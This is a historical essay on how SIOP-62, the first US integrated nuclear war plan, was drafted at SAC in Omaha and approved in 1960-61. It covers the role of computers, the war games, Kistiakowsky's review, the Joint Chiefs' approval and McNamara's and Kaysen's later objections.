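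"Less than 5 percent" and "extensive use" may describe the same operation. The Navy's figure could be a share of working hours, of steps in the process or of decisions. A computer can do in an hour what would take clerks weeks, so it may have done most of the arithmetic in very little of the working time. Kistiakowsky was interested in how much the machines affected the result, and after seeing them run he concluded that the effect was small.

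### Which steps used machines

The evidence on individual steps is uneven, and some of it comes from SIOP-63, for which the staff used similar methods.

| Step | How the staff did it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Storing and sorting target data | By machine, from forms that analysts had coded by hand | Clinard, on Air Force headquarters |
| Weighing military targets against cities and industry | By judgment, which the staff expressed as omega points | Burke |
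| Placing aiming points | By machine, using those points and a fixed yield | Kistiakowsky; the Navy memorandum |
| Estimating a weapon's chance of success | By arithmetic, using deductions that officers had chosen | Strategic Air Command |
| Assigning bombers and missiles | Probably by machine, then again by judgment | Kistiakowsky |
| Drawing routes | By hand | Strategic Air Command, on SIOP-63 |
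| Setting the order of arrivals | By joint teams of officers, perhaps with help from a machine | Burr |
| Estimating damage | At least partly by machine | BRL |
| Meeting the fallout limits | By calculation, after which planners changed the weapons and calculated again | Burke |

Finding conflicts in a timetable is repetitive work with a clear right answer, so it suits a computer better than deciding the value of a steelworks does. Surprisingly, the clearest evidence that the staff used a computer for it comes from May 1962, when the staff entered the flight plans for SIOP-63 into one. In 1960 the staff had only four months to make the whole plan, and using officers who knew SAC's methods may have been quicker than writing a new program.

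### Whether the Navy's figure can be trusted

The Navy badly wanted SAC's computers to be unimpressive. Burke had lost the argument over Omaha in August. Burr quotes him telling the secretary of the Navy, the day after his meeting with Eisenhower, that the Air Force's leaders were "smart and ruthless" and used "exactly the same techniques as the Communists". Six days after the memorandum on computers, Blackburn wrote to bring the Army over to the Navy's side.

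The inquiry's timing may also have lowered the figure. The Navy's investigators reported when the staff still had about five weeks left before the review in Omaha. Three days later, a progress report from the Joint Chiefs' liaison group still dealt with the alert force. If the staff used machines more in the last few weeks, when it had to fit the follow-on force into the timetable and check the fallout, the inquiry would have missed it.

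Still, the Navy had 41 officers on the planning staff, so it was in a good position to know. Even if the investigators missed three-quarters of the machine work, the true share would be below 20 percent.

Kistiakowsky's report is better evidence. He had no stake in whether the Air Force or the Navy controlled the targeting, and he thought the plan should go into effect. He relied on briefings by people who were trying to impress him with their machines, but he was not impressed. He was not hostile to computing, since he wanted later plans to make "more effective use of mathematical procedures". His report supports the Navy's main point that people were making the plan, though it does not confirm the figure of 5 percent.

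This point weakened only part of the case for planning in Omaha. If officers did 95 percent of the targeting by hand, the Joint Staff would have needed many trained officers to do it in Washington, and SAC already had them.

Access to a computer was a weaker reason to choose SAC. BRL lists a 704 at the David Taylor Model Basin in Washington, where the Navy used it for engineering and scientific problems, and Air Force headquarters also had use of one. SAC's advantage was its programs and the people who knew the target files. The Joint Chiefs could probably have had the programs copied for another 704, but they could not have duplicated the staff's knowledge of the files.

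### The war games of SIOP-62

On 5 December 1960, three days after the Joint Chiefs approved the plan, General Power ordered a war game to test it. Burke wanted a group in Washington to run the game under the Joint Chiefs' control. In a memorandum to the Navy's senior officers that month, he wrote that a game run by the planning staff "smacks of their inspecting themselves". Power gave the job to Major General C. M. Eisenhart, who headed the division responsible for the SIOP.

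Strategic Air Command's history describes two kinds of game. In the hand game, opposing teams would make decisions under rules that a control group enforced. The computer game would use a mathematical model with "random play", meaning the machine would settle uncertain events by chance. If a bomber has a 60 percent chance of getting through, the program in effect draws a number from 1 to 100 and counts the bomber as arriving if the number is 60 or less. It does the same for the other bombers and missiles, then plays the war again with new numbers.

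Repeated runs give a range of results as well as an average. If 100 bombers each have an independent 60 percent chance of getting through, about 60 do on average, but in roughly one run in thirty the total is below 50 or above 70. A game can also allow for strikes that depend on one another. If a missile fails to destroy a fighter base on the border, the program can lower the chances of every bomber due to fly past it. The formula the planners used to decide how many weapons to send treats each weapon separately, so it cannot show all the strikes along a corridor failing together.

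Both games depended on assumptions about Soviet defenses and American reliability. The planning staff's policy committee argued over these assumptions during the spring and summer of 1961. When its members could not agree, Power, who had directed the writing of the plan, chose the assumptions for testing it.

In early August the Navy sent Omaha the results of its own war game, the "Report of Simulation Investigation SIOP-62". Power thought its assumptions were unrealistic and its conclusions invalid. He also complained that civilian organisations had taken part and might have learned the strengths and weaknesses of American forces, though the Navy was confident that no secrets had leaked. He stopped all the planning staff's manual war games and had the information from them destroyed, then asked the Joint Chiefs to have other commands stop any games involving SAC's forces.

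Security is the only motive SAC's history gives for destroying the records in Omaha. Power's concern about secrecy was reasonable, and the Joint Chiefs barred civilian contractors from games of current war plans. But destroying the records would not have recovered anything the Navy's contractors might have leaked. Once the records were gone, nobody could compare the staff's hand games with the Navy's results.

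The Joint Chiefs did not give Power everything he wanted. They let commanders keep evaluating the parts of a plan that directly concerned them. But in November they assigned the gaming of joint war plans to both those commanders and Power, so the planning staff could continue to evaluate its own work.

The staff kept the computer evaluation but made it much less ambitious than they had first intended. It examined how many American bombers and missiles an enemy attack would destroy before launch, with either a third or half of the force on alert. The staff finished it late in 1961 and found that enemy action caused the most losses before launch. They also found that putting more of the force on alert increased the number of weapons that reached their targets.

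The second result is hardly surprising. In the extreme case, an attack destroys everything that is not on alert and nothing that is, so raising the share on alert from a third to half increases the surviving force by 50 percent. The size of the real effect depends on the attack the analysts assume. They urged caution about using any specific loss rate and wanted future games to cover a wide range of situations.

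The study came too late to influence the original version of the plan, which had been in effect since April. The Joint Chiefs ordered a comprehensive war game of SIOP-63 in April 1962.

### The claim that a machine produced the plan

SAC's briefers came close to this claim when they stressed to Kistiakowsky that their method was objective. Later writers have repeated it more loosely. In 2004 Burr passed on one author's suggestion that the SIOP amounted to "a stack of computer print-outs". In 2007, with more of SAC's history available, Burr called it a stack of strike timing sheets.

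Both descriptions could be accurate, since a computer can print a timing sheet. But a printout is poor evidence that a computer made the decisions on it. For example, Air Force headquarters used a machine to produce the printer's copy of the Bombing Encyclopedia, but analysts had written the entries. SAC's list of uses for its 704 is also poor evidence, because it includes "computation of war order option sheets", which could mean anything from designing an option to adding up the bombers in it.

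The reputation of SAC's computers helped the Air Force most in the summer of 1960, before the plan existed, when Gates had to decide who should write it. The computers made it seem technically necessary to do the work at SAC's headquarters in Omaha. Without them, the Air Force would have had to rely more on SAC's experience and the size of its force, and the other services could more easily have called its proposal a bid for power. By November the same argument had little effect on people who examined the work. Kistiakowsky saw through it in three days, and the Army was complaining that the points were arbitrary.

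One way to judge how much a calculation mattered is to ask whether the planners would have changed the plan if the result had been different. By this test, the calculation of aiming points mattered a great deal, because a different answer could have moved an explosion several miles, from one neighbourhood to another. But officers had already chosen the installations, their points and the size of the weapon before the machine began.

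The fallout calculations also changed the plan. According to Burke, the planners "juggled" it several times, changing the weight of weapons and the types of delivery until the fallout at selected check points was within the Joint Chiefs' limits. The calculations mattered because the Joint Chiefs had set these limits in advance and the plan could fail to meet them. But the planners had made the limits easier to meet by choosing to count only the largest weapon at each aiming point, and that human choice probably affected the result more than any machine did.

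The assignment of forces fails the test if it was one of the two results that officers redid. The omega points had less influence than their place in the process suggests, because weapons were so plentiful. The computer study of losses before launch could not have changed the original plan, which the staff had already finished.

These calculations could still make the plan look more certain than it was. The planners calculated the average chance of delivering a weapon to a tenth of a percent, such as 63.1 percent for all-weather aircraft, but the deductions behind SIOP-62's chances of success were rough round numbers, such as the "clobber factor" for low-level flying. Multiplying rough estimates produces decimals whether an officer uses a computer or a slide rule, and the extra digits add no information about Soviet defenses.

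A reviewer who wanted to challenge such a number had to know which estimates had gone into it, and usually only the planning staff could tell him. Blackburn warned on 1 November, without mentioning computers, that the staff would take over more and more of the Joint Chiefs' work in the name of urgency and the "unique experience of SAC personnel". He expected the Joint Chiefs to lose their "intimate knowledge" of the country's main war plan.

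## What Eisenhower's officials learned before they approved the plan

Burke thought he had already prevented what Blackburn was warning about. In his notes on the August meeting with Eisenhower, which the State Department later published, Burke wrote that the Joint Chiefs and the services would be able to "completely analyze, check and correct" the plan. Less than four months later, the Joint Chiefs approved the plan without having studied it, though they knew roughly how large the attack would be and several of them thought it was too large.

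### What Washington could see

In his draft orders, Gates required Power to submit a list of every installation under attack and, for each aiming point, the weapons, the forces that would deliver them and the installations they would hit. Power also had to summarize the expected damage in each country for an attack after full warning and for one launched at short notice. With these papers, a reviewer could have picked an airfield or a city and seen what the plan would do to it. Gates set aside three days, 14 to 16 December, for the commanders to review the plan with him and the Joint Chiefs.

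In the meantime the Joint Chiefs relied on their liaison group in Omaha, led by Brigadier General Berton Spivy of the Army. Two of its members were among the 23 people at the 14 September meeting where the policy committee approved the planning staff's ground rules. Spivy sent the minutes to Washington two days later, and Blouin and Ingelido circulated them to the Joint Chiefs "for information". One rule was that every available bomber and missile would take part in the attack, which did much to make the plan so large. The Joint Chiefs therefore had notice of this decision when the staff had barely begun to assign weapons, but nobody was asking them to approve it. The earliest criticism of the staff's methods in Burr's collection is Blackburn's list of questions of 12 October.

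The Joint Chiefs watched more closely from the middle of that month. They arranged briefings by the liaison group, asked Power for detailed information and had a working group of the Joint Staff analyze the target list and the plan. One of its tasks was to check whether the assigned weapons would do the damage the targeting policy required. This check could show whether the plan had too few weapons, but not whether it had far too many.

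Washington did win one argument, over the reference times for the attack. SAC had wanted two, apparently 15 minutes apart, and the Joint Staff wanted one. Spivy reported on 29 October that SAC had given way. This is the clearest case in Burr's collection of Washington changing SIOP-62 before its approval, but the change did not affect any target.

Secrecy also limited the review. On 25 November, six days before the meeting in Omaha, the Joint Staff sent Power a cable about Extremely Sensitive Information, a new category meant to restrict documents about the plan to people who needed them for their work. The restriction was reasonable, since anyone with the routes and arrival times would have known how to stop the bombers, but it also meant that fewer specialists could look for mistakes. Burr cites Peter Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* on how hard it was for civilian officials to see the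 SIOP even with the right clearances. In 2004 Burr thought it possible that no civilian official had ever seen it.

### Kistiakowsky's mission

Eisenhower asked Kistiakowsky, his science adviser, to report on the planning staff's methods. According to Burr, who again relies on Feaver, Power and the staff cooperated only because Eisenhower had signed a letter giving Kistiakowsky about as much authority as the secretary of defense. Kistiakowsky took Rathjens and Scoville with him and spent 3–5 November in briefings.

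Kistiakowsky told the president that the staff was following the Joint Chiefs' directives, which followed from Eisenhower's own approval of Study 2009. He thought the plan was the best anyone could expect under the circumstances and "should be put into effect". He also recommended an immediate review of the directive and the staff's procedures to improve later plans.

Censors removed most of Kistiakowsky's reasons from the published memorandum, but Burr found more of them in the copy that went to the Joint Chiefs. Kistiakowsky thought the damage criteria might lead to overkill and to "unjustified" demands for more forces. The plan assigned five weapons to some Soviet military targets, which he suggested was excessive in retaliation, perhaps because the airfields might be empty by then. He also questioned whether the United States would need to send the follow-on force if it struck first,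 because the alert force alone would do so much damage.

There was still a reason to recommend the plan despite these findings. If Eisenhower had rejected it, the commanders would have gone back to their separate, conflicting plans. Kistiakowsky thought that SIOP-62's targets and damage requirements came largely from SAC's earlier plans, so rejecting it would not necessarily have spared many people.

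Kistiakowsky's findings did not reach everyone who had to approve the plan in time. Gates heard them in November and asked him to brief the Joint Chiefs too. Kistiakowsky declined because he had gone to Omaha as the president's adviser and had not looked at the plan from a military point of view. Gates forwarded Kistiakowsky's report to the Joint Chiefs only on 20 January 1961, his last day in office. They had approved the plan seven weeks earlier.

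Even then they were slow to deal with it. In March General White, the Air Force chief, complained about a "misleading" comparison with Study 2009 but avoided the main criticisms. A Joint Staff memorandum called the error minor and unlikely to disturb the secretary of defense, and advised waiting for the planning staff's comments on the whole report. The staff finished those comments in June, more than two months after the plan took effect.

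### Eisenhower's reaction

The best source for what Eisenhower thought is the Office of the Historian's *Record of Meeting Between Burke and Aurand*. This transcript, from Burke's papers, records his talk with Captain Aurand, the president's naval aide, on the day in late November that Kistiakowsky briefed Eisenhower. It appears to be the record that Burr reported missing from the Navy's archives in 2004.

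According to Aurand, Eisenhower said he was hearing things about Omaha that "really frighten the devil out of me". He thought the United States already had too many bombs, and now the plan would call for many more. He was shocked to hear that there were 483 targets and said, "we've got to get this thing right down to the deterrence." That figure does not match any known total for the plan. It may have covered only some of the targets, or Aurand may have misremembered it. The finished plan had 1,043 aiming points, more than twice the number Eisenhower had heard.

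Power had assured Kistiakowsky that nobody would use the plan to justify larger forces. Aurand's account is unclear here, but Eisenhower seems to have answered that Power was crazy if he said that, because anyone who believed in the plan should ask for more forces. Eisenhower also said he had never thought much of Power.

The president had an alternative in mind. Each target would get "one whack" instead of ten. Satellites or other reconnaissance would then show what was still standing, and Polaris submarines would attack it. This could have saved many weapons. Suppose there are 100 targets and each weapon has a 60 percent chance of success. Sending four weapons to every target at once takes 400 weapons, and the chance that at least one succeeds against a given target is 97.4 percent. If the first wave sends only one weapon to each target, about 60 succeed. Sending three Polaris missiles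 to each of the other 40 targets brings the total to 220 weapons and gives the same 97.4 percent chance.

But this assumes that reconnaissance would quickly find every failure during a nuclear war. The submarines would also have needed enough missiles, and the Navy's first Polaris submarine had only just entered service. Any Soviet bombers and missiles that survived the first wave could attack while the United States was still looking for them. Eisenhower himself had insisted in August that all the forces strike their first blow at the same time.

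Aurand may have exaggerated Eisenhower's reaction, since he was a Navy officer telling Burke, the head of the Navy, that the president disliked an Air Force plan and liked the Navy's missile. Still, his account fits what Eisenhower had said about the limits of human endurance in 1958 and about overkill in February 1960.

None of the surviving accounts includes Eisenhower's own explanation for not stopping the plan, but he had little room to act. Kistiakowsky, who had just alarmed him, advised him not to disapprove it and to demand changes in the next one. Aurand suspected that Kistiakowsky was protecting himself. Kennedy had won the election on 8 November and would take office in less than two months, while the staff had needed almost four months to write SIOP-62. If Eisenhower had sent it back, Kennedy would probably have inherited the old plans and an unfinished replacement. Eisenhower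 had also said in August that he wanted to make the final decision before he left office, if he could.

Eisenhower could still have demanded a smaller plan and left his successor to wait for it. But he would have had to overrule Gates and probably reconsider the optimum mix, which he had approved himself.

### The briefing of 1–2 December

Gates, the Joint Chiefs and the commanders met in Omaha almost two weeks earlier than Gates's draft had proposed, and for two days instead of three. Soon afterwards, Burke wrote in his memorandum to the Navy's senior officers that Power and his staff had given a "very comprehensive and very smooth presentation" on how they had made the plan and why it was better than the old arrangements. He also reported "great pressure to approve" and said that Gates and the naval officers had asked nearly all the questions.

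According to Burke, those present approved the plan based on Power's presentation and "without study of SIOP by conferees". They could not have checked the targets, because the target list would not be ready for several more days. Gates's draft had called for a list of every installation each weapon was supposed to hit, but they did not have it when they approved the plan.

Burke reported "great disagreement" about how high the assurance of delivery should be for the most important targets. Everyone except the Air Force officers seemed to agree that it was probably already too high. The officers also saw photographs of what the planners meant by "moderate" damage, which to Burke "looked to be pretty severe". He wanted the next plan to make sure each target was "really destroyed once instead of several times", and he asked whether the United States should hold back part of the force for use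 after the first attack.

Burke nevertheless thought the approval was justified. All the regional commanders preferred this plan to the previous ones, and Navy officers had helped write it. He had not been able to read the plan, so he was in effect trusting the Navy's people in Omaha. This was reasonable for the Navy, but the Army and Marine Corps had far fewer people there.

Burke also had personal reasons to avoid another fight. According to the State Department record, after Twining accused the Navy in August of wanting to wreck the new arrangement, Burke complained to Gates about a "smear campaign" against him. A vote against the plan in December would have seemed to prove Twining right. Burke had apparently made up his mind before he got to Omaha. On 22 November he suggested to the Navy's fleet commanders that they treat the plan as a "good first effort" and press for changes to the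 criteria, because its critics could no longer stop it.

The rush was not strictly necessary. SIOP-62 was not due to take effect until 1 April 1961, four months after the meeting. The planning staff's timetable for SIOP-63 allowed two months between submitting the plan for approval and sending it to the commands, and three months for the commands to write their supporting plans. If the commands had also taken three months for SIOP-62, the Joint Chiefs could have spent December studying the plan without delaying it.

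### Shoup's question about China

The best-known story about the approval comes from Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon*, as Burr retells it. During the briefings, General Shoup of the Marine Corps saw a chart showing that the attack would kill tens of millions of Chinese. At the closing meeting he asked Power what would happen if China was not in the war, and whether there was an option to leave China out. Power reportedly said he hoped nobody would think of that, "because it would really screw up the plan". Shoup answered that a plan that killed millions of Chinese "when it isn't even their war" was not a good plan and was "not the American way".

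Kaplan based his account on interviews and published it in 1983, more than 20 years later. Burr knew of no records made at the meeting, and he was not certain that Kaplan was describing the session of 1–2 December. Burke did not mention the exchange in his memorandum, but this omission is only weak evidence against it, because he was writing about what the Navy needed to do next.

The exact words may be unreliable, but the substance is well supported. Shoup made the same objection in a paper the Joint Chiefs circulated in February 1961. That September, the Joint Chiefs told Kennedy that leaving out any category of targets would make the plan less effective, which fits Power's reported answer.

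In *Doomsday Delayed*, John Rubel, one of six assistant directors of research and engineering at the Pentagon, recalls how a selected group of civilian officials first learned about SIOP-62. His memoir presents the plan as deliberately designed to kill innocent people in the Soviet Union and China. The planners would have said that they were aiming at industry and military installations, but strikes on those targets would also have killed people living nearby.

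In his paper, Shoup argued that the plan was wrong and that it broke with national policy. In 1959 Eisenhower had approved a policy paper that called for attacking selected targets in the Soviet Union, "and as necessary in Communist China" and the other communist countries. Shoup took this to mean that planners had to distinguish between those countries, but SIOP-62 put them all on a single list. He acknowledged that the procedures for carrying out the plan mentioned withholding strikes, but he wanted precise provisions for withholding them routinely.

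The 1959 wording makes most sense if somebody waits until a war begins to decide whether an attack on China is necessary. SIOP-62 largely made that decision in advance. A defender of the plan could argue that the Joint Chiefs, who included Shoup, had already decided the attack was necessary, since their targeting policy spoke of the "Sino-Soviet Bloc" as one enemy, but that decision would also have been made before a war began.

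### Approval first, objections afterwards

The Joint Chiefs recorded their decision on 9 December. They found the target list and the plan "satisfactory for the integration of the initial national strategic attack" and told the commands to write their detailed plans. They also called for a review to find out what needed changing. The answers arrived over the next two months:

| Officer | Sent or circulated | What he wanted |
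|---|---|---|
| Burke, Navy | 30 December 1960 | Less damage and fewer civilian deaths; a study of worldwide fallout |
| Decker, Army | 17 January 1961 | More precise objectives; a fairer share of posts on the planning staff |
| Felt, Pacific Command | 18 January 1961 | Damage criteria that counted heat, fire and radiation |
| Lee, Atlantic Command | 26 January 1961 | A definition of the essential task; ways to stop the attack or leave out parts of it |
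| Shoup, Marine Corps | 11 February 1961 | Routine provisions for sparing some countries |

Lee also thought the plan used Polaris badly. The missile was not accurate enough to destroy hardened military targets, so he wanted to aim it at urban-industrial centers to deter an attack or retaliate for one. This would have let the United States keep threatening Soviet cities without relying on vulnerable bombers, but it would not have made an attack less deadly for the people living there.

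Several of these complaints predated the plan's approval. The Army had drafted its criticisms in mid-November, and Burke had told the Navy's commanders that the Army's criticisms were close to his own. Felt, however, reported on 18 January, almost seven weeks after the approval, that a "preliminary review" of the plan had confirmed his doubts.

Burr's summaries do not mention anyone asking the Joint Chiefs to withdraw their approval or postpone the starting date. The officers who objected to features of SIOP-62 had got a hearing, but the plan took effect on 1 April 1961 with those features still in it. That day, the Joint Chiefs sent the planning staff a memorandum telling them to study the damage criteria, the assurance of delivery, the point system and ways to add flexibility. The footnotes of Strategic Air Command's history give the memorandum's subject as actions to improve the next plan.

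### Was Blackburn right?

Several of the Joint Chiefs knew the plan was excessive when they approved it. They had the ground rules and the figures for the alert force well before the meeting, and by 22 November Burke knew the size of the minimum list and how high an assurance of delivery the staff required. Blackburn had predicted in November a "progressive isolation of the JCS" from knowledge of their main war plan. If he meant that they would not know what was happening in Omaha, he was mostly wrong, at least about 1960.

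The officials did not know enough to propose specific changes. An officer who thought the target list was too long had to say which aiming points to drop, and then work out which bombers were relying on those strikes. Blackburn wrote that having experienced planners might become the "price of admission" for influencing later plans, and he wanted the Army to send more people to Omaha so that it would have such planners.

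The system arguably worked as intended. In a paper that appears to concern a later SIOP, the Joint Chiefs of Staff divided control into three parts. They gave guidance, the planning staff prepared the plan, and the Chiefs approved it. Whether they could accept a plan depended considerably on whether their guidance had been adequate. By this standard SIOP-62 was acceptable, because Gates's own draft of the policy required a 90 percent chance of severe damage to Soviet nuclear forces, and Kistiakowsky had confirmed that the staff was following its directives. If officials dislike the result of their own instructions but the plan is better than the old ones, it is sensible to put it into effect and change the instructions for the next plan, as the Joint Chiefs set out to do.

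Gates and the Joint Chiefs settled the percentages in the guidance in August, before anyone had worked out how many weapons they would require. The first totals for the alert force arrived at the end of October, and a month later the only decision left was whether to approve the plan. If Burke's account is right, the Joint Chiefs had not freely chosen the guidance. He told Aurand that Gates had given them the choice of signing it themselves or letting Gates sign it.

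The guidance also left important decisions to the planners in Omaha. It set a minimum assurance of delivery but no maximum, so the staff was still obeying it when it aimed for 97 percent. Kistiakowsky found that the staff had followed its directives, but this offers limited reassurance because a much larger attack could have followed them too. Burr notes that the final policy omitted the Joint Staff draft's order of priority among targets, so the planners had to set their own. Gates's draft did call for restraint by telling planners to count the damage from neighbouring explosions, but the Atlantic Command's representative was still asking for fuller attention to this in June 1961.

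On balance, the officials controlled the plan's general purpose much better than its size. Blackburn was right that power was moving to Omaha, although this did not depend on keeping the Joint Chiefs ignorant. An official who wanted a smaller attack in December 1960 would have had to ask the planning staff for another plan and wait months for it. Power, who would have been in charge of writing it, told the Joint Chiefs in February 1961 that he saw no need for new guidance.

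## What McNamara and the Kennedy White House objected to

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, wanted new guidance. He visited Omaha on 4 February 1961, two weeks after taking office, and by the autumn he, his staff and the White House had questioned nearly everything that made SIOP-62 so large and so hard to change. They mostly argued in the planners' own terms, using probabilities and numbers of weapons. The Joint Chiefs accepted many of their aims but defended the plan. The argument became urgent that summer, when a crisis over Berlin meant Kennedy might have to decide whether to use the plan.

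### McNamara's visit to Omaha

The archival catalogue SNAC lists a film of McNamara touring SAC headquarters in 1961, almost certainly on this visit. His deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, came with him, as did York and General Lyman Lemnitzer, who had succeeded Twining as chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Power and Parker were among the officers who met them.

Two accounts of the briefing survive, both dated 6 February: a memorandum by the planning staff and a cable from Parker to Burke. Burr, who published both, considers the cable particularly informative. Parker knew of McNamara's background in probability and was impressed by his "penetrating" questions about damage probabilities, assurance of delivery and the effectiveness of the force, but found him "weak in his knowledge of weapons effects". McNamara wanted missiles to replace bombers and a larger share of the force to be on alert. He thought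 the damage criteria were a problem, and was especially concerned about the expected damage to the Soviet Union, China and the satellite countries.

One of McNamara's objections was that if planners sent four weapons to make sure that one arrived, several probably would, which could produce "fantastic" levels of fallout. Figures that Kaysen gave that September show the effect across the whole plan. The full force carried 3,423 weapons with an average 56.8 percent chance of delivery, so about 1,940 would reach 1,077 aiming points. The planners had counted only one weapon per aiming point when they checked the plan against the fallout limits, so they had left out more than 850 explosions, over 40 percent of the total.

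McNamara's reasoning did not allow for weapons that a Soviet attack would destroy before launch. If an attack destroyed half of them, the average weapon's chance of arriving would fall to about 28 percent. On average, only about one weapon in four would then arrive, and there would be a 26 percent chance that all four failed. Four weapons might therefore be too few for retaliation, even if they were far too many for a preemptive attack.

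His weakness on weapons effects also mattered, because the fallout depended partly on how many of the arriving weapons burst on the ground. McNamara had good reason to worry, but he could not have known in February how bad the fallout would be.

In Burr's summaries, neither account describes McNamara as disgusted. Parker wrote to the head of the Navy two days after the visit and reported sharp questions and specific concerns. He did not report disgust, though the head of the Navy would have been glad to hear that an Air Force plan had provoked it. Accounts of McNamara's disgust come from later writers. Burr wrote in 2007 that the plan "appalled" McNamara, and Kaplan and York published accounts of the briefing in the 1980s. They may well be right about his feelings.

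The planners had calculated the chance that at least one weapon would reach each target, and McNamara wanted them to calculate how many would explode and what they would do. The required percentages were a matter of judgment, and York had just told him that changing one of them could halve or double the force. In March, according to an official history that the National Security Archive obtained, McNamara told the Joint Chiefs to review the planning staff's organization and planning.

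### WSEG-50 and the case for sparing cities

McNamara had already heard a reason to doubt the plan's emphasis on Soviet nuclear forces. On 26 January, analysts briefed him on WSEG-50, a study by the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, the Pentagon body that Kistiakowsky had recommended to help the planners in Omaha. They did not think the United States could rely on counterforce (attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces) alone to prevent "unacceptable levels of damage" to itself, even if it struck first. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, they expected each superpower to be able to keep a retaliatory force that the other could not neutralize without a major technological breakthrough.

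Burke had reached a similar conclusion, telling the Navy's commanders in November 1960 that preemptive attacks would "not prevent serious damage on the United States". If he and the analysts were right, the last few percentage points of assurance of destroying Soviet bases, which took so many weapons, would save few American lives, because a handful of surviving Soviet weapons could still destroy the largest American cities.

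The analysts wanted the United States to have more than a small force, one that could clearly do great damage however a war began. But they thought the country should threaten to use that force only over issues it had no other way to resolve, and should build up other forces with its allies to meet local aggression locally.

In early 1961 McNamara also heard a briefing from William Kaufmann of the RAND Corporation, a research organization that worked mainly for the Air Force. Kaufmann favored a counterforce strategy in which the United States would first attack Soviet military forces, sparing cities, and keep a well-protected reserve that could destroy Soviet cities later. Burr credits this "no cities" concept to Pentagon officials and RAND consultants as a group.

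The strategy was supposed to give Soviet leaders a reason to spare American cities. Suppose the Soviet Union has 30 missiles left after an American attack. If the attack has already destroyed Soviet cities, its leaders have little more to lose by firing all 30 at American cities. If Soviet cities are intact and the United States has 300 weapons in reserve, they risk losing those cities by firing.

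WSEG-50 did not refute this argument, because the strategy allowed for some Soviet weapons surviving. But the strategy depended on how Soviet leaders chose to use them. Those leaders would have to recognize American restraint during a nuclear attack, believe it would last and still be able to control their own forces. SIOP-62 made all of this unlikely. Its first attack would hit cities and government control centers, and Kaysen found that the plan provided no reserve except aircraft that returned and could fly again.

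### The May memorandum and the Joint Chiefs' reply

Daniel Ellsberg, then working in the Pentagon's Office of International Security Affairs, drafted a memorandum that put these ideas to the military. Gilpatric sent it to the Joint Chiefs, who forwarded it to the field commanders on 9 May. Burr counts it among the first high-level attempts by McNamara's Pentagon to press the military for flexible response, selected nuclear options and reserve forces.

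The Joint Chiefs also received a draft of a new Basic National Security Policy, a general statement of strategy. In February, Kennedy had ordered a revision of Eisenhower's version, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*. The draft proposed a controlled response in a general war, with pauses for negotiation.

Lemnitzer (1961) replied to McNamara for the Joint Chiefs in *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, June 15*. He agreed that the United States should have more control over its response, cause less unnecessary destruction and keep enough power after the first exchange to impose its will. But he wrote that adopting or declaring the proposed policy at that time "would undermine the credibility of our deterrent and increase the risk of defeat".

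Lemnitzer thought that the policy could work only if the enemy and America's nuclear-armed allies developed the ability to follow a similar one. He also thought there would be little time to study Soviet intentions without losing the initiative. In his view, a war plan required intensive training and must not exceed "the capacity of man for its execution". He added that thermonuclear weapons could not be very selective and that many military targets were close to where people lived. Until American forces were less vulnerable, he did not want to hold back a reserve if that weakened the initial attack.

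His argument about deterrence is strongest if Soviet leaders might risk a war they expected to stay limited. The opposing argument is that they might not believe a threat to kill tens of millions of people over a much smaller provocation. Which argument is better depends on the provocation, since an all-out response is believable after an all-out attack on the United States but much less so after Soviet troops block a road to Berlin.

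New options could weaken deterrence only if the Soviet Union knew about them, so concern about deterrence was no reason to refuse the president a secret alternative plan. But the Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* explains that McNamara's strategy of controlled response depended largely on telling potential enemies as much as possible about American capabilities and intentions, so that they would plan in a similar way. The Joint Chiefs were therefore right to consider how a declared policy would affect deterrence.

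Lemnitzer claimed that the plan was more flexible than its numbered options suggested, and he promised that SIOP-63 would identify this flexibility more clearly. The Joint Chiefs would also study new options for withholding limited parts of the force from the first attack. But they would not add any before SIOP-63, which was more than a year away, and they advised against definitive action until the government had settled the Basic National Security Policy.

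He attached seven submissions from commanders, who generally agreed with him. Two came from Power, one as director of the planning staff and one as head of SAC. All the commanders saw an urgent need for communications and control systems that would survive an attack. McNamara could hardly disagree, since a controlled response was impossible without them. But the Joint Chiefs took the weakness of the existing systems as a reason to wait.

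### Berlin and the false alarm problem

In the summer of 1961 the Soviet Union was threatening to sign a separate peace treaty with East Germany and let it control access to West Berlin. The American Prospect's *U.S. Military Plan Nuclear First Strike 1963* (1994) describes how shaken Kennedy was by his meeting in Vienna with Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, a month before the crisis broke out in July. American contingency plans called for increasingly large ground operations to restore access to the city. If Soviet forces defeated them all, the United States would have to give in or move to general war.

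In a memorandum of 5 September to Taylor, Kennedy's military representative, Kaysen considered whether SIOP-62 suited such a crisis. He had been working for McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, for about a month. He told an interviewer for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that he joined as a senior member of the National Security Council staff and later became Bundy's deputy. In a short profile for a colleague at the Joint Chiefs, an officer wrote that Kaysen was "said to have considerable status and influence".

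He thought months of tension could well produce a false alarm serious enough to launch SAC. If the United States then recalled the bombers, they would need hours on the ground before launching again, and the forces still in reserve might have the wrong targets. He wanted SAC to consider giving parts of the force alternate targets, so that whatever was ready could always attack something useful. Lemnitzer's argument for simplicity is much weaker here, because this change would help even commanders who wanted only an all-out attack.

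Kaysen also objected to using the plan for an American first strike. The planners expected even the alert force to kill 55 percent of the people in Soviet cities, counting only deaths within 72 hours. Kaysen asked whether this was "really an appropriate next step" after Soviet forces had beaten back three American or allied divisions in Germany, and whether the president would be ready to take it. He thought the Soviet Union would most likely retaliate against American and European cities.

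### The smaller attack that Kaysen sketched

As an alternative, Kaysen outlined a surprise attack on the forces that could reach the United States. It would use bombers, because there were few American missiles and they were not reliable or accurate enough. The bombers would cross the Soviet border at many points, flying low to avoid radar. He worked out how many would be needed:

| Step | Number |
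|---|---|
| Home bases of heavy and medium bombers | 46 |
| Aiming points at intercontinental missile sites (eight sites, two points each) | 16 |
| Aiming points in the first wave | 62 |
| Points close enough for a bomber to hit on the way to or from another | 21 |
| Bombers needed over their targets | 41 |
| Bombers needed if a quarter are lost | 55 |

About an hour later, other aircraft would attack 26 staging bases, from which Soviet bombers could fly on to the United States. This made 88 aiming points in all, compared with 1,077 in SIOP-62. The first wave would drop all its bombs within 15 minutes, enough time to fly about 110 nautical miles at 450 knots, so only some bombers could attack a second target.

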